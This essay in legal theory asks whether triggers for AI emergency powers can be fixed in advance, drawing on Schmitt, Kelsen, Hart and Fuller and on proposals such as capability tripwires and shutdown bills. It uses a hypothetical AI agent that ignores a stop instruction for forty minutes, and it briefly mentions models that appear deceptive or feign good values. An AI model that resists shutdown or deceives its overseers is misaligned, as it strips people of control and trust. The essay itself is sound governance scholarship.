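# Can an AI emergency be defined in advance? Open texture and the judgement that a trigger has been met

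## Advance triggers for an AI emergency and the two claims made against them

An advance trigger for an AI emergency is a rule, set before anything has gone wrong, that a stated emergency response may or must follow if a stated condition holds. Governments have long used triggers in finance and public health. AI developers began to publish their own in late 2023, and legislators have since drafted more. Legal and political theorists have long doubted such rules because someone still has to decide that the emergency has arrived, and that person may hold the power the rule was meant to bind.

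Suppose a one-sentence law allows the minister to order an AI system shut down if it escapes its operator's control. The escape is the condition, meaning the facts that must hold, and the shutdown order is the response. Before the minister can lawfully act, somebody has to find that a particular system has escaped its operator's control. A finding that the condition does or does not hold is a determination, and whoever makes it is the determiner. The determiner could be the minister, a court, a technical agency, the company itself, or a monitoring program that cuts the power when a reading passes a limit. This law doesn't specify a determiner, so in practice the minister who wants to give the order would probably make the finding as well.

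The word "may" also matters a good deal, because a minister who finds that the condition holds can still decide to wait. If the word were "must", the response would follow from the determination without a second decision.

### What the determiner has to supply

Written out, the reasoning has three lines:

1. If an AI system has escaped its operator's control, the minister may order it shut down.
2. This system has escaped its operator's control.
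3. So the minister may order this system shut down.

The argument has the general form (1) if condition C holds, then measure M may be taken; (2) C holds here; (3) so M may be taken here. The legislature wrote (1), perhaps years ago, and (3) follows from (1) and (2) by logic alone. The determination is (2), which someone has to add when the case comes up.

Lawyers call this pattern a syllogism. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick defended it against critics who thought deduction had little to do with how judges decide. He considered "rule plus facts yields conclusion" the essential truth about applying law. But as Sopiński (2019) recounts in *Neil McCormick's Theory of Legal Reasoning and Its Evolution*, he also held that in hard cases a judge can deduce the conclusion only after settling other problems that deduction cannot settle.

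A murder case in Alexy (2003), *On Balancing and Subsumption*, shows how much line 2 can leave unstated. The norm is that whoever commits murder gets life imprisonment. The fact is that a man killed someone who was asleep and had taken no special precautions. Sleep does not appear in the norm, so Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, has to add three premises to derive the life sentence: killing a sleeping person is knowingly taking advantage of a defenceless and unsuspecting victim, doing that is killing treacherously, and killing treacherously is murder.

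The invented trigger needs the same sort of bridge. Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to manage its servers, and the agent keeps starting new jobs for forty minutes after an engineer tells it to stop. The engineer's log records jobs and minutes, while the law uses the words "escapes" and "control". To apply the law to the log, somebody has to assert at least that ignoring a stop instruction for forty minutes is a loss of control, and that a system has escaped if its operator has lost control of it.

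Alexy adds that a valid deduction justifies nothing until each premise has its own justification. He argues that the deduction is not only for show, even if all the real decisions lie in the choice of premises, because we can see from its form which premises a decision needs and how they must connect. That seems right, and it matters for emergency powers in particular because a court or a parliament can then ask the minister for any missing premise.

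Four different questions can arise over line 2, or over whether to act on it.

People can disagree about what a trigger's words mean. An operator might have "control" of a system as long as they can switch it off, or only while it does what they want. The server agent has escaped control on the second reading, but perhaps not on the first. MacCormick called this the problem of interpretation. When a condition has two readings, the judge must choose between them before any deduction can start.

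One question is what happened. The stop instruction may never have reached the agent, for example, or a second engineer may have restarted the jobs. Logs and witnesses can help answer this question in a way that dictionaries and case law cannot. Textbook statements of the syllogism tend to obscure it. Tatiana Duarte's working definition, for instance, describes the second premise as a set of facts that, supported by evidence, fulfil the legal conditions. This combines establishing what happened and deciding whether it meets those conditions into one step.

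People can agree on what a trigger's words mean and on what happened, and still be unsure whether the facts fall under the words. MacCormick called this the problem of classification. Suppose the minister's lawyers settle that "control" means the ability to switch the system off, and the engineers agree that no ordinary command would have stopped the agent, though cutting the power to the whole building would have. It is still unclear whether the operator had control. As Sopiński quotes H.L.A. Hart, the English legal philosopher whose work MacCormick built on, "logic is silent on how to classify particulars". The line between classification and interpretation is thin, though. In MacCormick's own treatment, the judge who has to classify some facts once again ends up choosing between two readings of the rule.

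The result of following a rule can seem absurd even when its words are plain and the facts are undisputed. The standard example is a law of Bologna under which anyone who drew blood in the streets was to be punished with the utmost severity. A surgeon opened the vein of a man who had fallen down in the street in a fit. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), reproduced by FindLaw, the US Supreme Court approved the judgment that the law did not extend to the surgeon, and reasoned that courts should presume a legislature intended exceptions that avoid absurd results. Similarly, if the runaway agent also runs a hospital's ventilators, an immediate shutdown may kill the patients. A minister who "may" order the shutdown can wait until the patients are safe, but if the law says "must", somebody has to read an exception into a text that has none.

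MacCormick also listed a problem he called relevance, which arises when the facts seem to call for a legal response but no existing rule covers them. A government facing an AI emergency that nobody foresaw would have this problem, because it would have no trigger to apply.

### Ten deaths or catastrophic risk

The drafter of a trigger can make some of these questions easier, but doing so has a drawback. Lawyers distinguish a rule, in a narrow sense of the word, which states its condition in specific terms such as "ten deaths", from a standard, which uses evaluative terms such as "catastrophic risk". Both examples come from current proposals. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists among its conditions unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment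 in the UK Parliament, relies on "catastrophic risk", which it defines with further evaluative words such as "severe" and "large-scale".

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to interpret and apply, both for people deciding how to behave and for whoever judges them later. Rules also include some cases they should leave out and miss others they should include. A ten-death rule would exclude nine deaths from a system that is still running and dangerous, but include ten deaths from a fault the developer has already repaired.

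A number makes the first question easier to answer, since "ten" needs little interpretation. It helps less with the others, because someone still has to establish that the AI system caused the deaths and that nobody intended the conduct that led to them.

### Why people want the condition fixed beforehand

The most obvious reason to define triggers in advance is speed. A government that first has to argue about whether it has any power to act will act late. Triggers also restrain officials, because a minister who must point to a condition in a statute cannot so easily shut down a company's system out of panic or political dislike. Developers benefit too because, as Kaplow argues of rules generally, people are more likely to comply when they can easily work out beforehand how a rule applies to what they are about to do.

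Advance triggers also let people agree before their interests become fixed. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, makes this case for promises by AI developers that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not. People who expect the capability within months can sign because they would get protections soon, and people who never expect it can sign because they think the promise will require little beyond some testing. A capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

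In Karnofsky's worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough that the person has a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes turn part of this standard into a rule by defining "substantial" as, for instance, more than 10 percent, and the malicious person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He leaves "catastrophically damaging" undefined. Determining whether a model has crossed the tripwire is even harder than defining it. The ideal test would give such people the model and see whether they succeeded in making and releasing the weapon. Nobody can run that test, so testers use safer and easier substitutes. Karnofsky accepts that it will probably never be possible to rule out fully that a given model has crossed the line.

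*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to fix triggers early. It argues that someone writing in 2020 would have asked for a pause if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or feigned good values. It adds that models have since done or "nearly-done" everything on a list of such triggers, so companies should pause now. The argument has some force, but whether a model has "nearly-done" something is a matter of judgement, and a company with a model to sell may well judge differently.

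In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) credit if-then commitments with fixing who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. They also warn that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block joint action, and that developers' thresholds differ substantially, with no reliable way to confirm a crossing. Parties can agree on a condition in advance and still disagree about whether it has been met.

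Legislatures have begun to turn such promises into duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that sets out what they will do when a model passes dangerous capability thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Under the law, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury also triggers a duty to report it within 24 hours.

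The most general recent request comes from Chatham House, a London policy institute. In March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rivalry between the US and China, weak institutions and private control of the technology make binding international rules on AI nearly impossible for now, but that a crisis may briefly make them possible. They therefore want governments to prepare in "low-pressure" times. Their model is a draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (a group of refrigerant gases) that was ready for years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

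At home, they want each government to hold a set of contingency powers "automatically activated under specific, pre-defined 'trigger' conditions". These powers would let a government demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on operations and open international crisis channels. Courts would set limits, and a strict transparency regime would guard against misuse. They write that the aim is not "a regime of exception" that escapes democratic accountability.

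The recommendation does not specify who or what would determine that the condition holds. "Automatically" may mean only that no further vote or declaration is necessary once it does, which is sensible. It may also suggest that nobody need determine that the condition holds, but Wilkinson and colleagues offer no mechanism for that at the level of government. The nearest thing in the paper is the circuit breaker, a safeguard that developers would build into an AI system and that trips when the system's output meets certain conditions, so that a machine makes the determination. Wilkinson and colleagues want national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to have formal roles in a crisis, but they do not give them this job, although the institutes would be an obvious choice. The omission matters because, in their own history of COVID-19, disputed origins and politicised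 expertise kept states from acting together, and a disputed AI incident would probably go the same way.

### The application claim and the relocation claim

Two claims against advance triggers are easy to confuse. The application claim is that no trigger applies itself, so every use of one requires a judgement that the case fits. This covers clear cases as well as disputed ones like that of the server agent. If an AI system has plainly killed twelve people and nobody doubts that a ten-death condition holds, anyone who makes the claim has to say that a judgement took place there too, even if no one noticed it.

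The relocation claim goes further, holding that a trigger therefore only moves the sovereign decision to whoever determines that the trigger has been met. The language comes from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist for whom the sovereign is whoever decides that an emergency exists. If the claim is right, the one-sentence law does not restrain the minister at all, because a minister who could once shut a system down by declaring an emergency can now do it by declaring that the system has escaped control. If a court or an agency makes the determination instead, it holds the sovereign decision.

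The application claim could be true even if the relocation claim is false. The relocation claim follows only with a further premise, roughly that whoever has to judge is free to judge as they please, or that nobody can correct them. Suppose a hospital doctor reads a test result, and a positive reading puts a whole ward in quarantine. Reading the result takes judgement, but a second laboratory can repeat the test, the hospital can dismiss a doctor who invents results, and no one would call the doctor sovereign over the ward. The application claim does not settle whether a minister's finding about an AI system is enough like the doctor's reading.

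The difference between the two claims matters to anyone drafting such a law. If only the application claim holds, the drafter can still limit the power by choosing the determiner well, specifying what evidence the determiner must show, and letting someone else overturn the finding. If the relocation claim also holds, those choices settle who has the power but don't limit it.

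## Article 48 of the Weimar constitution and Schmitt's argument

Schmitt developed his view of sovereignty while German lawyers were arguing over a real emergency power, Article 48 of the 1919 Weimar constitution. The article had two triggers. Under Article 48(1), if a Land (federal state) failed to carry out its duties under the constitution or laws of the Reich, the president could compel it to do so, with the army if necessary. Under Article 48(2), if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the measures necessary to restore them. For that purpose he could also temporarily suspend seven listed rights, including personal liberty, free expression and property.

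The president decided whether either trigger had been met. His decrees needed the signature of the chancellor or another minister, but he also appointed the chancellor. Nobody outside the government had to agree beforehand that the condition held. After taking a measure, the president had to inform parliament, the Reichstag, at once and revoke the measure if it demanded this.

A majority could therefore undo a decree without proving that the president had misjudged the facts. But Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag when it demanded revocation, as the constitutional lawyer Anna-Bettina Kaiser explains in her chapter of *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* (Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025). President Paul von Hindenburg did this in July 1930, when the Reichstag voted to revoke his emergency budget decrees. He then issued a new set while there was no parliament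 to object. The decrees also dealt with a budget deficit, whereas the phrase "public security and order" suggests riots and uprisings.

Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 more than a hundred times in the republic's early years. Kaiser thinks the republic might have collapsed without it, so she does not treat the article as a mistake from the start. Hindenburg later used the same text to ruin the republic Ebert had used it to save, and its wording did little to stop him.

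### Two arguments in *Political Theology*

*Political Theology*, published in 1922 (English edition: Schmitt, 2005), opens with Schmitt's most famous sentence, that the sovereign is "he who decides on the state of exception". "State of exception" was then the ordinary German legal term for powers like those in Article 48, but Schmitt was provoked by an older dispute. Between 1859 and 1866 the king of Prussia wanted a larger army and the lower house of parliament refused to pay for it. The Prussian constitution required the king and both chambers to agree on a budget, and had no rule for what should happen if they did not. Two leading commentators, Georg Meyer and Gerhard Anschütz, wrote that "constitutional law stops here". Schmitt thought that a theory of constitutional law had to deal with such a case.

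Schmitt argued that nobody can anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or spell out what will have to be done about it, so the most a constitution can do is indicate who may act.

Schmitt is probably right that the worst emergencies cannot be foreseen, but this is an objection to listing emergencies in advance, which Article 48(2) did not do. Its phrase "public security and order" covers kinds of disaster that nobody in 1919 had imagined, and "necessary" measures leaves the response open as well. The drafters had in effect already accepted that they could not foresee every emergency, and chose a standard over a rule for that reason. Even an incomplete list can be useful, since a condition set at ten deaths still works when an AI system has killed ten people.

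Schmitt's other argument is a version of the application claim. He held that every concrete legal decision, in quiet times as well as in a crisis, contains something that the norm did not supply. *The End of Law*, Scheuerman's (2020) critical study of his legal thought, quotes his phrase "All law is 'situational law'". Schmitt allowed that in normal times the independent part of the decision "recedes to a minimum", but he did not think it could disappear. Careful drafting cannot answer this argument. But the argument applies to a parking fine as much as to a civil war, so by itself it does not show that emergencies differ from other cases.

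### From the judge to the sovereign

Schmitt had first made the argument about judges. When he was a student, orthodox German scholars held that the statutes contained an answer to every case, and that a trained jurist could extract it by logic alone. Hermann Kantorowicz, a leading critic of this view, caricatured the jurist as an official in a small room with a statute book and a thinking machine. He objected that statutes contain vague words, and that judges have no objective test for choosing a technique of interpretation when the wording does not settle a case.

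Schmitt agreed, and went further in *Gesetz und Urteil* (1912), or *Statute and Judgment*. *Carl Schmitt's Early Legal-Theoretical Writings*, Vinx and Zeitlin's English edition of the book, reconstructs his reasoning. A judge is supposed to obey the statute, but in a difficult case must first interpret what it commands. The resulting answer cannot prove that the interpretation was correct, because it is the product of that interpretation. Adding a command to follow the statute faithfully would not help, since judges would have to interpret that command too. Lawyers often say that a judge should decide as the legislature would have done had it foreseen the case. Schmitt objects that they add this without thinking, when it is "something altogether different" from applying what the legislature did decide.

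In 1912, Schmitt thought that judges add something the norm leaves out, but that they still have to answer to their colleagues. He accepted that statutes give clear guidance in some cases, and that judges should normally follow it. His general test was that a decision is correct if another judge, meaning an ordinary trained jurist of the day, would have decided the same way. He thought this explained why judges give reasons, why several sit together on important cases, and why they consider what higher courts are likely to say.

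Scheuerman objects that the test can work only if judges think alike, as the conservative German judges of 1912 largely did. In 1933, after joining the Nazi party, Schmitt demanded racial uniformity. He endorsed the expulsion of Jews from the civil service and argued that only ethnic Germans could properly judge a case under German law. Scheuerman sees continuity between the earlier book and the later one, though he grants that the earlier one has no trace of the racial doctrine.

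Schmitt dropped the colleagues from his argument over the ten years after 1912. In a 1914 book he separated law from power so sharply that only the state could connect them, and concluded that the state adds some sheer power whenever it puts a norm into effect. He extended the point from judges to administrators and wartime commanders in a 1917 essay. In *Dictatorship* (1921) he distinguished a commissarial dictator, who sets rules aside for a time to restore the existing order, from a sovereign dictator, who uses the crisis to found a new one. At that point he still wanted lawyers to read Article 48 narrowly. By 1924 he was telling an audience of constitutional lawyers that the president could override parts of the constitution beyond the seven listed rights, and most of them disagreed.

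The argument of 1922 can be set out in five lines:

1. Legal norms presuppose a more or less normal situation, because nobody can apply them in chaos.
2. No norm can settle in advance whether the situation is normal, since emergencies are unforeseeable and no norm settles its own application.
3. So somebody has to decide whether the situation is normal or exceptional.
4. Whoever decides that it is exceptional may suspend the whole legal order to save the state.
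5. A person with that power stands above the law and is the sovereign.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt concluded that no legal order can function without a sovereign authority, even though modern liberal constitutions do not acknowledge one.

The reasoning is fairly strong support for the claim that somebody has to decide. The step from line 3 to line 4 changes this to the claim that somebody decides unbound by law, and neither the argument about foresight nor the one about application supports that change. A president may have to judge whether riots amount to a serious disturbance, and still have no authority to call a quiet week a disturbance or to suspend a right other than the seven Article 48 lists.

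Schmitt's argument depends partly on how he defines his terms. According to Jacques, in *Law, Decision, Necessity*, a sovereign decision counts as a decision in Schmitt's sense only if it is free of any norm. By that definition, a president who honestly checks the facts against Article 48 has not made a decision, which seems odd. Schmitt also changed the meaning of "state of exception". Kaiser points out in Kumm and colleagues that the legal term covered the suspension of particular rights, while Schmitt used it for the suspension of the entire legal order. His meaning might fit a country after a nuclear attack, but it does not fit the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments restricted movement and assembly and most of the law stayed in force.

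Scheuerman draws another argument from the 1914 book. If what the state adds to a norm is sheer power, it is hard to see what could limit that power. But we can doubt the premise. Suppose a statute sets the sentence for a crime at between two and five years. A judge who chooses three has added something that the statute did not contain, but still could not have chosen ten.

Schmitt's defenders have a better, practical reply, which is that limits restrain whoever decides that an emergency exists only if somebody can enforce them in time. Ten years after *Political Theology*, Schmitt helped to argue a case in which timely enforcement was the difficulty.

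### Prussia against the Reich

Prussia was the largest Land, with about three-fifths of Germany's population and its own large police force. In the summer of 1932 a coalition led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun still governed it as a caretaker, because no party or alliance had won a majority in the April election. On 17 July a Nazi march through Altona, a Prussian town beside Hamburg, ended in street fighting and gunfire that killed 18 people. Hindenburg had already signed an undated decree against the Prussian government on 14 July. On 20 July the Reich government dated it and put it into force under both Article 48(1) and Article 48(2). The decree made the chancellor, Franz von Papen, Reich commissioner for Prussia and authorised him to remove the Prussian ministers and take over their work. Papen removed Braun and the interior minister, Carl Severing, that day.

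Prussia took the Reich to the State Court in Leipzig, which heard constitutional disputes between the Reich and the Länder. On 25 July the court refused to suspend the decree while the case was pending. Schmitt represented the Reich at the October hearings with two other law professors, Carl Bilfinger and Erwin Jacobi. Anschütz, whose remark about the budget conflict had provoked *Political Theology*, argued against the Reich.

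In its judgment of 25 October, the court considered the two conditions separately. The Reich had accused the Prussian government of failing in its duties, particularly by being too soft on the Communists. The court found no breach of duty, so Article 48(1) could not support the decree. But it held that the violence and political tension of that summer met the condition in Article 48(2), and that the president could reasonably think it necessary to bring the Prussian police and administration temporarily under the Reich's control.

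The court then limited how far the response could go. The commissioner could temporarily take over the ministers' powers inside Prussia, but he could not take away their position as the constitutional government of the Land, or their right to represent it in the Reichsrat (the national chamber of the Länder), before the Prussian parliament or in dealings with other Länder.

If Schmitt's theory is about what law can do, this judgment is good evidence against it. The president had determined that two conditions held. The court heard both sides, rejected one determination, accepted the other, and cut back the measures he had based on them. Schmitt's own part in the case is also awkward for the theory, because he argued before the judges that the decree was lawful, and a sovereign above the law would not need that defence.

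The court's ruling in October 1932 had little effect on who held power in Prussia. Papen's commissioners had already spent three months replacing senior officials and police chiefs. Braun's ministers recovered their titles and their right to speak for Prussia, but not control of the police or the civil service. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry as a commissioner, which gave him control of the police. On 6 February Hindenburg transferred the ministers' remaining powers to the Reich commissioner under Article 48(1), the ground that the court had rejected in October.

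The court failed to protect Prussia mainly because the judges had no quick remedy and nobody willing to enforce a stronger one. Vague wording mattered less, since "duties" was definite enough for them to say that Prussia had not broken any. A more precise condition would probably not have saved Braun's government, but a court order in July putting its ministers back in charge of the police might at least have slowed Papen down.

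### Kelsen's frame

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist and Schmitt's main theoretical opponent, accepted that applying a norm involves choice but denied that anything about sovereignty followed from this. Scheuerman quotes a passage in which Kelsen says that a legal norm cannot settle every detail of the act that applies it, and so is only "a frame to be filled by this act". The sentence of two to five years is a simple frame, since it rules out ten years but lets the judge choose within the range.

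Kelsen held that almost every act of applying law, at each level of a legal system, also partly makes law. A parliament applies the constitution by passing a statute, which is new law. A judge who applies the statute makes a further norm, which binds the two parties in the case. The officer who enforces the ruling also has something left to choose, perhaps only the timing. If adding what a norm left open were enough to make someone sovereign, parliament, judge and officer would all be sovereign, and the word would no longer distinguish anyone. Kelsen's view is more sweeping than that of Hart, who confined serious doubt to a penumbra around each rule's clear cases.

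Scheuerman reads *Political Theology* as turning each judge or administrator into a "miniature" dictator. Kelsen could have agreed that they all exercise some power but questioned whether it is dictatorship, since each works within limits that someone else has set.

In 1931 Schmitt and Kelsen argued with each other over who should guard the constitution. Schmitt wanted the president to do it, partly because he thought a true court should only apply definite norms to facts. Kelsen pointed out in his reply that this argument relied on a view of the judge as an automaton. Schmitt had attacked much the same view in 1912.

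Kelsen's frame fits Article 48(2) quite well. The article ruled out emergency measures in a country at peace and the suspension of freedom of religion, which was not among the seven rights it allowed to be suspended. It left wide discretion over how much violence was serious and which measures were necessary. Kelsen offers little help in choosing among the permitted options, because he regarded that choice as an act of will that legal science cannot guide. He later conceded that a body whose decisions are final may make valid law outside the frame. His reply therefore defeats the inference that whoever makes the choice is sovereign, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody will keep the decision-maker within the frame.

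### Discretion in emergencies

An emergency widens the frame further, because officials have poor information and little time, and there may be no earlier case to compare. Someone could accept Kelsen's account of ordinary law and still side with Schmitt about emergencies, arguing that so much discretion amounts to having no law.

One answer is that Schmitt was wrong to treat norm and decision as separate. What counts as a serious disturbance depends partly on the cases in which presidents and courts have applied the phrase, and each new use adds another. Even an official who breaks with past practice acts for some reason, which others can state and test once the danger is over. On this view, decisions that involve more discretion differ only in degree from those that involve less. But if nobody could have known at the time which standard applied, it is hard to justify punishing an official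 afterwards for failing to meet it, and an official who fears such punishment may not act when action is necessary.

The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus also thinks law has something to offer in an emergency, but he is much more worried about courts that only appear to apply it. In *The Constitution of Law*, he calls a space without legal controls a black hole, and a space with some controls, which may be too weak to protect anybody, a grey hole. He warns that judges can make matters worse if they approve whatever has a basis in statute and call this the rule of law, because this gives the government a respectability it has not earned.

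Dyzenhaus's example from apartheid South Africa shows how a legislature can word a condition so that the official applying it is free to decide whether it has been met. A 1963 law allowed the police to hold certain suspects for interrogation for up to 90 days, or until they had answered all questions satisfactorily "in the opinion of the Commissioner of Police", and no court could order their release. When the police denied reading matter to one detainee, Albie Sachs, two provincial judges held that this was punishment, and that courts could still correct an officer's discretion over the conditions of detention. South Africa's highest court overruled them. Dyzenhaus argues that lower-court judges who resisted in this way show that the law contained resources most of their colleagues declined to use. If he is right, the drafters and the senior judges were as responsible for the commissioner's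 freedom as anything in the nature of norms.

The British *Belmarsh* case of 2004 is closer to how a trigger ordinarily works. After the attacks of September 2001, the UK government declared an emergency so it could depart from its human rights obligations and detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the detention power, largely because it was discriminatory, since British citizens who seemed just as dangerous stayed free. Dyzenhaus notes that, of the judges in the majority, only Lord Hoffmann questioned whether there was an emergency at all. The others let the government's determination stand and examined its response.

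Testing the response to an emergency can still reveal something about the judgement that the emergency exists. Dyzenhaus argues that if the government saw no need to detain dangerous citizens, its case about the extent of the emergency looks much weaker. The ruling left the statute in force, because under the Human Rights Act the judges could only declare it incompatible with human rights and leave the next step to the government and Parliament. The government and Parliament gave way, unlike Hindenburg in February 1933, and in 2005 Parliament replaced detention with restrictions on suspects outside prison.

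## The rule against vehicles in the park and Hart's open texture

Unlike Kelsen, Hart thought that in most cases a rule leaves officials no choice. He called the uncertainty at the edges of a rule its "open texture", a term the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in his 1945 paper "Verifiability".

Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that a sentence has meaning only if observation could test it. On the strict version of this view, a sentence's meaning is the way we would verify it. Waismann replied with an example. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, and we go and look at it, stroke it and hear it purr. The animal might still grow to a gigantic size next week, or die and come back to life. Our present use of the word "cat" would not tell us whether to call it a very strange cat or a member of some new species. So no list of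 observations conclusively proves the sentence or means the same thing as it.

People hardly ever hesitate over the word "cat", so it is not vague in the way that "heap" is, but Waismann argued that it could become vague. He called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness" (quoted in Thornton 2023, *Closing In on Open Texture*). A better definition can remove vagueness, for instance by fixing how many grains make a heap, but it cannot remove open texture. Chemists can define gold so as to exclude silver and platinum and still not know whether to count as gold a substance that reacts exactly like it but emits a new kind of radiation. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann's conclusion that there "will always remain a margin of uncertainty". Waismann did not think this mattered much in daily life, where a concept is good enough if it does its job.

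*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw a boundary. The objection is fair and also applies to law, where courts have drawn many boundaries in deciding cases that no statute mentions.

### Hart's park

Hart brought the idea of open texture into legal theory in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that no vehicle may be taken into the park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes. In a 1958 article, Hart had called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra.

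A case in the penumbra shares some features with the plain cases and lacks others. Like cars, roller skates make noise and can knock people over, but they are small and give off no fumes. The official at the gate has to decide whether they resemble a car closely enough in the respects that matter, and Hart accepted that this is in effect a choice. Facts do not come already labelled, he wrote, "nor can the rule itself step forward to claim its own instances". Hart's point is close to the application claim.

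Hart gave two causes for the doubt. The first is ignorance of fact, because nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. The second, which follows from the first, is that our aims are unsettled for the cases we did not foresee. A council that bans vehicles has decided that peace in the park matters more than the convenience of drivers, but if nobody on the council thought of electric toy cars, it has not decided whether peace matters more than a child's pleasure in one. The official who meets the toy car has to decide that, and in doing so decides what "vehicle" means in this rule. A dictionary would be little help, because the council never decided what it wanted in such a case.

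Drafters can shrink the penumbra by defining a vehicle as, for instance, anything with wheels and a motor. The rule would then ban the toy car, but also an electric wheelchair. Hart thought such definitions made rules more certain but meant "blindly prejudging" cases that people could decide sensibly only when they arose. He therefore regarded some openness as an advantage.

Hart credited Waismann with the idea of open texture but changed it a good deal. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) points out that Waismann worried about events nobody could imagine, while Hart's legislators could easily have imagined roller skates but happened to be thinking about cars. Bix also argues that Hart's case for judicial discretion rests on policy rather than on the nature of language, since judges could freeze the meaning of every word if they wanted to. Thornton goes further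 and concludes that Waismann and Hart described different phenomena, with Hart's much nearer to ordinary vagueness.

The difference affects what careful drafting can achieve. Bix imagines a drafter who spends hours listing everything in a park that someone might call a vehicle. Most of Hart's doubtful cases would disappear, and the remaining gaps would start to resemble Waismann's. A trigger for AI emergencies probably has more of these remaining gaps than a park rule, because AI systems change faster than parks.

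### What stays plain

Hart held that legal rules work smoothly in the great majority of ordinary cases, even though their open texture leaves some cases uncertain. General words would be useless for communication if people did not agree about familiar cases, such as whether a bus is a vehicle, and doubts about the toy car give no reason to doubt those.

Hart thought that an official deciding a case in the penumbra exercises discretion. In a talk at Harvard in 1956, which the *Harvard Law Review* printed only in 2013, he described discretion as choosing in a way that one can defend as wise, on a principle that others could accept. He distinguished this from following a clear rule and from merely pleasing oneself. Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, gives Hart's examples. Someone who stands for the national anthem because the rule requires it has no discretion, and someone who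 takes a martini at a party because they like martinis is not exercising any.

If Hart is right, the application claim is true of plain cases only in a thin sense. Somebody has to recognise the bus as a bus, but has nothing to decide. The relocation claim fares worse, because it needs an official who is free to judge at will, and Hart's official is not free in the core and owes reasons in the penumbra. (Whether that helps when nobody can overturn a plainly wrong finding is a separate problem, which Hart discussed through the scorer in a game.)

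Hart also explains why some subjects suit definite rules better than others. We can forbid killing by rule because its harm nearly always outweighs other considerations, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. We cannot do the same for carelessness, since how much care is reasonable depends on how burdensome the precautions would be in each situation. By this test, ten deaths is a promising trigger condition. "Loss of control" looks more like carelessness, because losing control of a program that sorts holiday photographs may not matter at all.

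For subjects of the second sort, Hart described how legislatures enact a general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and have a specialist body turn it into detailed rules for each industry after hearing evidence. An AI agency could turn "loss of control" into detailed rules in the same way before any emergency, when there is time to argue.

### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, attacked the idea of a core in his reply to Hart's 1958 article. He imagined that some residents want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Others think it would be an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck belongs in the core or the penumbra. It is as much a vehicle as any truck on the road, yet hardly anyone would think the council meant the rule to cover monuments.

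He gave another example, a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger whose train is late nods off upright on a bench. A man with a blanket and pillow has settled down for the night but is still awake. Only the passenger has broken the rule as it is worded.

Fuller concluded that nobody applies words without some idea of what the rule is for. A noisy car seems a plain case because it would have to stay out whether the council wanted quiet or wanted to protect pedestrians, so we never notice that we are considering the purpose. He also objected to interpreting words one at a time, because an order to report all "improvements" promptly means different things in a hospital ward and a town planning office.

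Hart could reply that the truck is puzzling only because it is obviously a vehicle, and that the objectors would have no argument if the word had no settled core. He later conceded part of Fuller's point. Dajović quotes him as accepting that "the obvious or agreed purpose of a rule" can settle a case that the words leave open, but Fuller needed purpose to be able to unsettle a case that the words decide.

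Frederick Schauer, another American legal philosopher, seems to have the best answer. He distinguishes being unsure whether a rule covers a case from being sure that it does and disliking the result. The memorial truck is a vehicle in the park, so the rule forbids it. Fuller showed that applying a clear rule can be silly. Whether an official may then set the rule aside depends on how much power the legal system gives its officials, which can vary between systems. The surgeon of Bologna fits this analysis, since he undoubtedly drew blood in the street and a court would have to make an exception to spare him.

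Some rule-governed activities allow no such exceptions. Atria (2001), in *On Law and Legal Reasoning*, borrows the philosopher John Rawls's example of a baseball batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole. The batter must either be joking or not understand baseball. But a lawyer who argues that a man should not inherit under the will of someone he murdered is making a serious argument that may succeed.

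Under Schauer's distinction, a minister who thinks a shutdown would do more harm than good should still find that the emergency trigger has been met if its words apply. The minister can then decline to act or, if the rule says "must", ask whoever has the power to suspend the response to do so. Finding that the trigger has not been met would also avoid the shutdown this time, but it would leave a false reading of the words for the next case.

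### How people apply such rules

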